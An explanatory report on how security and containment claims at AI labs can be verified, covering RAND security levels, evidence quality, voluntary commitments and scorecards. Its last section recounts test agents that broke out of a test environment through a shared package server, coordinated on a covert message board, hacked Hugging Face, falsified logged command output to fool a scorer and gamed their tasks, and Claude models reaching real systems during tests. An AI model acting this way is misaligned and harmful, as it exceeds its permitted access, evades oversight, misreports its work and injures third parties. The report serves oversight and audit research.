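# Verifying security and containment practice at AI laboratories in different countries

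## What security and containment mean, and what it takes to verify them

Frontier developers, the companies and institutes that train AI models at or near the most capable level, make claims about their security and containment. Security means protecting models, code and systems against outside attackers and insiders. Containment means keeping a model under training or test from reaching systems it is not authorised to use. Verification means checking such claims against evidence that the claimant does not fully control. Little verification happens yet. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judge that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. The problem is international because a thief can run a stolen model from any country, and a model that gets out of a test in one country can break into a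 company in another.

Most of the security debate is about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and a thief can do so without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Running a stolen one costs far less. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), puts the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

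### Keeping attackers out and keeping models in

A reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026 is an example of a security failure. According to the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a third-party contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model.

Containment can fail without an intruder, when the AI system itself breaks out. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in the first known breakout by Google's AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites this report.

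A laboratory can be good at either security or containment and poor at the other, because an attacker has to gain access, while a model under test already has some. Researchers give the model a computer, tools and often login credentials to carry out tasks. A limit on outbound traffic is a strong protection against weight theft, but it does almost nothing to stop a model from attacking someone else's server. If the weights fill one terabyte and the network lets out one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than eleven days, long enough for somebody to notice. A ten-kilobyte attack script would get out in a hundredth of a second.

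A laboratory could also do the reverse, testing its models on machines with no network connection while its researchers keep copies of the weights on their laptops. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware, though the practice is probably disappearing.

Security and containment overlap somewhat. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, treat a misaligned model (roughly, one pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) as a form of insider threat, and they expect defences against hostile states to cover much of the danger. But their draft leaves measures aimed specifically at such models to later versions. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, list threat models for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure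 as work still to be done.

### RAND's five security levels

Security, at least, has a common scale. RAND grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest attacker the protection should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions of the attackers, with rough figures for staff, time and money.

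| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
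| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources |

The main practical jump is between SL3 and SL4, where the attacker gains a state's legal cover and its ability to intercept communications. The top cyber powers can run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year. RAND says an SL4 system can "likely" thwart most of the operations it is meant to withstand, but only that one could "plausibly" claim the same for an SL5 system.

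RAND lists the minimum measures a system would probably need at each level. At SL3 these include two independent layers of defence, an insider-threat programme, and software interfaces that make it hard for authorised staff to copy the weights. SL4 raises the number of layers to four and adds hardware that caps the rate of output. SL5 raises the number to eight and puts weights that are not in production use on a completely isolated network.

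RAND describes these lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and the experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An inspector who confirmed every SL4 measure would therefore still not know whether the system could survive an SL4 attacker. The scale also covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, so a developer could truthfully claim SL4 even if its containment were terrible.

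Little is publicly known about how secure AI developers are in 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside estimate, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3, which would mean they are protected against criminals and insiders but not against states. The FAR.AI speaker, before giving another outside estimate, said that the answer is "not publicly stated anywhere". Bengio and colleagues report that security varies across the industry and give no single grade. They say that some developers have committed to defending against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

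Bengio and colleagues also knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND does count at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, though a leak can happen without a break-in.

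RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI among its contributors, published version 0.1 of an SL5 standard, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, so that laboratories have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

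### When the developer publishes the weights

The scale applies only when a developer wants to keep its weights private. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and RAND notes that there is then no value in securing particular copies. A developer cannot make published weights private again.

A developer that publishes its weights still has things worth stealing. Until release day, the weights of its next model are as sensitive as any other developer's. It also has what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, which can leak through a conversation or a glance at somebody's screen. They use a parallel set of levels for these, and accept that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. A developer that publishes its weights would presumably aim for a higher level on insights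 than on weights.

Containment during training matters as much for a model whose weights will be published as for a closed one. In both cases, the developer lets the model write and run code on powerful machines, perhaps in thousands of copies at once. If one copy breaks into a hospital's network, the harm is the same whether or not the weights are later published. After publication, everyone who retrains or tests the model also needs a sound test environment of their own. A comparison between developers therefore has to assess weight security and containment separately, because weak protection of weights may mean little at a developer that was about to publish them anyway, but weak containment is a fault at any developer.

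### Certificates and control catalogues

Companies often answer questions about security by citing a certificate or a recognised standard, such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An accredited auditor who grants an ISO 27001 certificate confirms that, within a stated scope, the company has a working process for identifying risks, choosing controls, assigning responsibility and reviewing the results. This does not establish that the company's defences would stop any particular attacker.

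For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against set criteria for security and, if the company wishes, related matters such as confidentiality and availability. In a Type 1 report, the accountants give an opinion on the design of the controls on one date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period of months.

NIST, the American standards agency, publishes long catalogues of controls, such as SP 800-53, from which an organisation selects. A company can say that it follows a catalogue, but the catalogue is no proof of this, so somebody else has to check. The catalogues do provide a shared vocabulary. RAND's SL3 list includes the measures in SP 800-171, another NIST catalogue, or an equivalent. Its SL4 list includes compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding American government baseline for cloud services. Thiergart and colleagues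 wrote their SL5 draft as a set of additions to SP 800-53.

The problem with certificates is usually their scope. RAND distinguishes five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations on a customer's premises. A SOC 2 report on the paid service may cover only the public service. It would then exclude the research clusters, where staff train and test unreleased models, and even an accurate report would provide almost no evidence about their security. Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole organisation by one part of it an abstraction error. This error is serious for model weights, because a single poorly guarded copy on a research cluster defeats the protection around all the others.

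### Ranking the evidence

The kinds of evidence about practice, roughly from weakest to strongest, are a company's statement, its documents, interviews with its staff, technical tests, and continuous presence. To see how they differ, suppose a developer says that the environment where it tests a new model has no internet access.

A company's statement that an environment has "no internet access" shows what the company is willing to be held to, which has some value if a court or regulator can punish a false statement. But the statement doesn't define the phrase. Engineers may use it for an environment that can still download software packages through an internal server, which may itself be online.

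Documents settle part of this. A network diagram and the firewall rules would show the package server and any approved exceptions, but they describe the environment as somebody intended it. If an engineer opened a connection to fix a failing test and never wrote it down, the diagram won't show it.

Interviews are good for finding out about workarounds, deadline pressure and confusion over who is responsible, and a checker can compare one person's account with another's. They miss whatever the staff do not know or would rather not say. Whether interviews are better evidence than documents is debatable, since an untampered traffic log is more reliable than a rehearsed conversation.

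A technical test checks containment directly instead of relying on accounts of it. The tester works inside the environment and tries to get out by opening connections, looking up outside addresses or going through the package server. Getting out disproves the claim that the environment is contained. A failed attempt shows only that this tester found no way out of this environment on this day, and a capable model with thousands of attempts may do better. Testing only a sample of environments can also miss holes. If a developer runs 400 such environments and four have a hole, an inspector who picks 20 at random has about an 81 per cent chance of missing all four. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, the inspector would need to test more than half of them.

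Continuous presence lets an assessor see changes that a one-time inspection would miss. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for a period with access to internal material. Such an assessor could watch traffic during real training runs, and would see the connection open on Tuesday and stay open. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want automated monitoring to catch configuration changes between deeper reviews. An assessor on site can still miss what nobody logs and what the company keeps in another building. Assessors may also become lenient toward hosts whom they see every day and who control their access.

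Brundage and colleagues similarly rank whole audits by how far the auditor has to take the company's word. They describe the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1, as the peak of current practice. At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and only AAL-4 would let an auditor rule out deception on any matter of substance. So even a very good audit now rests partly on trust that the company is not hiding something important.

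There is also no agreed method for verifying security and containment. Gekker and colleagues drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and research, and ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the field's most important unfinished tasks. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits, as the paper discloses. The finding is consistent with what Brundage and colleagues report, so the conflict of interest is probably not a reason to dismiss it.

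### Comparable practice, and five questions for every case

Two developers have comparable practice when they protect against the same threats to a similar degree and evidence of similar strength shows it. If one laboratory claims SL3 in a blog post and another claims SL3 after an outside team has spent a month attacking its systems, the two may be equally secure, but nobody can tell from this evidence.

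RAND accepts that an organisation may reach the same security goal by means other than those in its benchmark, so laboratories do not need identical controls. Identical controls also do not guarantee equal protection, particularly across borders. RAND warns that developers will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil. The scale also relies on American documents, so an assessor elsewhere would have to decide what counts as equivalent to FedRAMP High before using the scale.

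Arrangements as different as a company pledge, a state law and an international inspectorate are easier to compare if we ask the same questions about each. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a regime needs an institution with authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one of these four elements was weak, more firms failed to adopt security measures.

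The first four questions below draw on those elements, with verification split in two because access varies so much. Comparison across borders calls for a fifth:

1. Who sets the requirement?
2. Who checks it?
3. What may the checkers see?
4. What follows a failure?
5. Can another country rely on the result?

The last question is the hardest, and it barely arises within a single country. Assessors see confidential material on the condition that they don't disclose it. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full audit report, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. A foreign government would usually be an outsider. Even if the assessor had spent months inside the laboratory and tested everything, that government would see only the summary or redacted report, and would have to decide how far to trust the people who wrote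 it.

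## Company pledges and the scorecards that compare them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the main attempt to get AI companies in different countries to make the same promises. The British and South Korean governments announced these voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, after sixteen companies had agreed to them. Nine of the companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty signatories from six countries. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are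 not among them.

### What the signatories promised

The wording on security is loose. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, the companies promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased model weights. Because they promise only to invest, a company could technically keep the pledge by hiring one more security engineer.

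Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own rules on which risks it tests for and which protections it then applies. The framework had to cover "robust security controls for unreleased model weights", but each company could decide what counts as robust and against which attackers.

The commitments do not specifically address containment. The companies agreed to assess risks during training "as appropriate", which could be read generously to include test environments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the launch press release, gives misuse by bad actors as its example of a risk.

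The commitments also include no inspections or penalties. Companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess whether they follow their own frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. They agreed to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. They also agreed to share further details, "as appropriate", with "trusted actors" such as the government of the country where they have their headquarters. Anthropic might therefore show its defences to the US government and Zhipu might show its own to the Chinese government, but the commitments give neither government a right to see what the other is shown.

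In the strongest commitment, the companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds they have set. But they reserved the right to change their approach to every numbered commitment, including this one, as long as they explained the change publicly.

### Who published a framework

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The twelve include nine of the eleven American signatories, but only three of the nine from elsewhere (Naver, G42 and Cohere). METR's earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, says that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework.

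Ten months after the deadline, the December list still didn't include Mistral or any of the three Chinese signatories. Some of the missing companies arguably don't train frontier models, in which case the commitments require little of them. That excuse is weaker for Mistral and Z.ai, because the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, included both in its scorecard of leading developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no published framework from either company in the summer of 2026.

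### What the current texts contain

The table compares the security promises of six developers from three countries. The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly follow the Future of Life Institute's summaries of their frameworks. "Not mentioned" means the summary doesn't cover the point. The full framework may cover it, and the company's practice may be better or worse than its written promises.

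| Developer | Attacker named | Controls named | Outside check promised | Date of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Individuals and fairly small teams, in its recommendations for the whole industry | Keep or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections; explore new security measures | Third-party review of whether it follows its procedures; outside review of its risk reports | April 2026 (version 3.2; version 3.4 followed in July) |
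| OpenAI (US) | Not mentioned | Security controls once a model reaches "High" capability; in a later statement, training without live internet access | Not mentioned; an internal group advises and a board committee oversees | April 2025; later statement November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind (US owner, based in Britain) | Given through RAND's levels, from SL2 or above to SL4 | RAND's goals and principles, without its concrete measures | None, according to the index | April 2026 |
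| Meta (US) | "Competent, incentivized adversaries" who misuse the model | Filters, rate limits, identity checks and logging against misuse; weight security not mentioned | Not mentioned | April 2026 |
| Mistral (France) | No framework; insiders, in the Seoul text | No framework; "robust security controls" in the Seoul text | Silent | May 2024 |
| Z.ai (China) | No framework; insiders, in the Seoul text | No framework; the Seoul wording, plus Chinese industry commitments on encrypting data and controlling access | Silent | May 2024; July 2025 |

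Google DeepMind is the only one of the six whose entry uses a public scale, so its promise is the easiest to examine. It recommends security at or somewhat above SL2, the level meant to stop opportunistic hackers, for models that could give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. The outside estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap* is that frontier companies are already broadly at SL3, so the written goal for dangerous weapons knowledge may be lower than current practice.

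Google DeepMind also adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of measures. This is reasonable, since RAND accepts that there are other ways to reach a security level, but it means outside checkers have no list of measures to verify.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses at Critical. The framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, but did not define those safeguards. OpenAI was still working out its response when Astra, a model that might require it, was nearly finished. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls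 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

For Mistral and Z.ai, the table shows only that outsiders have no specific promise to hold them to. This is not evidence of weak practice, because a company can guard its weights well without publishing anything about it. Both companies also release the weights of many of their models, so they have fewer weights to protect.

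### The AI Safety Index

Scorecards are meant to make such uneven material comparable. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The experts chose their own weights for the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

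| Developer | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The index has no grade for security. The institute writes that it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. The index comes closest in its safety frameworks domain, where one of the four indicators, risk treatment, covers three areas, including control over who can access a model. The institute calls this "containment", though it is closer to security. If the experts weighted everything equally, access control would make up 1/72 of a company's overall grade.

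Even that small share is based mostly on what companies have written. The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also counts answering its own survey as an indicator. Some of the index measures results, such as how models score on safety tests and how companies have handled harm to users, but none of this shows whether a thief could copy the weights.

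The low grades are especially hard to interpret. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published framework, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- in that domain and the other two got an F. The institute attributes the small difference to dedicated safety teams at Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It also gave the experts a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American publication habits. This correction is sensible, but it means the grades mix what American companies say about themselves with what the Chinese government requires of companies. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their regulatory environment.

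METR's narrower comparison identifies what the published policies have in common, including information security measures, safeguards on released models and arrangements for accountability. This helps show which promises have become normal in the industry. The comparison measures disclosure even more directly than the index does, because METR can only compare companies that have published something.

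A third group, SaferAI, also rates company frameworks, but its ratings are not a fully independent check on the index. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, and its own experts did only the scoring. Any agreement between the two would be partly due to their use of the same material.

### Anthropic rewrites its own policy

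Anthropic's framework has the highest grade and is also the clearest example of a company changing its own pledge. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to pause if it could not protect a dangerous model well enough, which was effectively the penalty for inadequate security.

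Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The Future of Life Institute, which assessed version 3.2, found that Anthropic's own commitments are less ambitious than its recommendations for the industry. One reviewer for the institute's index said Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on its competitors.

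Under version 3.2, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by comparing its models and protections with those of its competitors. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a group of trustees with a say in how the company is run) must both explicitly approve it.

Version 3.0 also contains rules for outside review of the company's risk reports, including how to select the reviewers and what access they get, so it would be unfair to call the rewrite a pure retreat. In April, according to Anthropic's change log, the trust gained the power to request such reviews and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. There was also a practical reason for the rewrite, since a pledge to stop at a threshold is hard to keep if nobody can tell where the threshold is. According to the article *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with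 New Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic admitted that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

Still, Anthropic decided all of this by itself, and it kept making changes. Versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 took effect on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May, according to a timeline by Tech Jacks Solutions. Anthropic brought in version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version in under five months. The index's experts graded version 3.2, although version 3.3 had taken effect eight days before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

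The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped their pause pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement. The Seoul commitments are weak because they allow changes that a company explains in public, so these companies probably haven't broken them.

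### The case for self-regulation

Self-regulation is fast. Anthropic published its first framework eight months before the Seoul summit, and companies headquartered in six countries later accepted the same text without a treaty. The pledges may also have made laws easier to write. At the launch in Seoul, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and that prediction has proved fairly accurate. California, for example, now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to explain how its practices fit the new rules in California and the European Union. But a company can tighten or loosen its own rules within a month, and the 2026 versions of the frameworks contain examples of both.

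Developers' expertise is also a good reason for them to test their own systems. They know those systems best, and some tests need tools that few outsiders have. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI sets teams of its strongest models to work on its own test environments, where they try to reach the internet or contact models they should be isolated from. An ordinary inspector could not do this without OpenAI's help. However, being needed to run such tests doesn't mean that developers alone should judge the results. OpenAI's leadership can reject its internal advisory group's recommendations about safeguards. The company's expertise was also not enough to prevent one of its containment failures, in July 2026, and it described this system only after that failure.

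The strongest argument for publishing little is that details of a laboratory's defences, such as its firewall rules, would help attackers. This justifies keeping public documents short, but it does not justify avoiding all outside checks. A company can say which attackers it aims to stop without revealing how. Google DeepMind publishes its target security levels, and it is hard to see how they would help a thief. A company can also show the details to an assessor in confidence, and the Seoul signatories accepted as much when they agreed to share more with trusted actors.

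Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the Seoul commitments to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. METR's list of common elements suggests he was partly right about standards. But neither the public nor the Future of Life Institute's experts can yet judge whether companies are doing enough on security. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the same commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them, and the record since then supports him.

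Competition makes the missing checks a bigger problem. Anthropic may now weigh its competitors' protections when it decides whether to go ahead. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in light of the risks that other companies' models already create, but it must say so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm must not rise, and its own safeguards must remain more protective than theirs. To apply such rules honestly, a company has to know how well its competitors protect their models, including competitors in other countries. Companies rarely disclose this. A developer in San Francisco mostly has to guess how Z.ai guards its unreleased weights, and it has a commercial reason to assume that Z.ai guards them badly.

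## The containment failures of 2026 and how they came to light

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line.) The incident is the best-documented containment failure so far. OpenAI and Hugging Face each published an account, and outside researchers examined part of the evidence at OpenAI's offices.

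### What the test was meant to confine

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. An agent passes by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target program. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking.

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal server that was connected to the internet. OpenAI also intended each agent to work alone, although they all shared that server.

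Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents rarely gave up on such tasks. Some had budgets large enough to run for days and spent much of that time looking for ways to cheat.

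### From a note in May to a breach in July

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble started two months before the breach. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way through the server to the internet. An internal team saw signs of both the message board and the internet access around then, but the people who handled the next alarms didn't know what the message board was or why it mattered.

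On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server, and OpenAI discovered how much control they had. It took the server offline, closed the hole it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents were back on the internet through a different hole and had a new message board.

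On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used credentials like these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of the company's production servers and download four of its private code repositories.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, and it cut off the intruders on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, described an attack by an autonomous AI system of unknown origin, which the company had reported to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe.

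OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, when the agents were attacking its internal network. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to the software developer Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. That alert might never have come if the agents had stopped after Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and would probably have contacted OpenAI.

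In its first public post about the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the activity on its own network, but the post left out the warnings of May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported those warnings when the technical report came out on 26 August. The first post also described the main model as "pre-release", which OpenAI corrected a week after the post to a research prototype that it had never intended to release.

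### Six days on site

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, published a joint report on the same day as OpenAI's. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is unusually frank about the terms of the investigation, which makes it a good test of what an outside investigation can currently verify.

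OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, almost all about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise, the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned fixes. The investigation therefore verified a good deal about the agents' behaviour but almost nothing about OpenAI's containment.

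The three investigators had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the unedited reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

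At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of intrusion. On their last return visit they got almost 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check whether this set was complete, they took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent whose transcript they had. They concluded that these agents accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check could not rule out a gap in both, but it was much better than accepting the company's assurance.

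On other matters, the investigators had only OpenAI's assurance. They couldn't run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents because OpenAI had blocked access to it, including, it said, for its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and OpenAI attested that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and that date. Yet OpenAI's own report places the agents' long-lasting control of the package server, and the decision not to stop the test, within those ten days. OpenAI may have meant only steps that led directly to Hugging Face, but the investigators had no way to find out.

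### When the logs and the tools are suspect

The agents had also tampered with the evidence, falsifying the recorded output of some commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. The cases investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Still, system logs are normally among the best evidence an auditor can get, and here the agents under investigation could write to them. Agents also had administrator access to the server that held the message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages but could not rule it out.

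The three investigators could not read all the material in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This OpenAI model was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators caught late, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but doubted that they would have noticed if it had.

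They also needed OpenAI to remove the model's cyber filters before it would process the material properly. Hugging Face had hit the same problem in July, when commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. An outside investigator should probably bring an open-weight model too, since otherwise the company under investigation controls both the evidence and the tool for analysing it.

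OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the report discloses any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and their admission makes those conclusions more credible. But any assessor who needs an invitation to the next investigation will face the same pressure.

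### Where the two reports differ

The outside report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37 (Fortune, 2026), and the outside report covers a narrower subject in much more detail. It found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. In the version on Redwood's site, Wijk and colleagues add that, once the attack had picked up, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. Many of them noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

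The reports differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the board, but went on because they had wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In August, OpenAI accepted that many of the agents already had the right flag, but it still listed looking up solutions as a primary driver. The difference matters because hiding the answers better might not have prevented the attack.

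OpenAI's report is the only source for most of the important information about containment, including the missed warnings and the agents' later spread through OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but OpenAI had hired them. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the joint report, that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or confirm its claims.

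The admissions in OpenAI's report are probably accurate, since a company has little reason to invent its own failures. But nobody outside the company has been able to determine whether it admitted everything.

### Other companies look at their own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained access to three organisations' real systems. The models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, according to PBS News. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

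Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found these incidents in six, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. To have a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would have had to read about 55,000.

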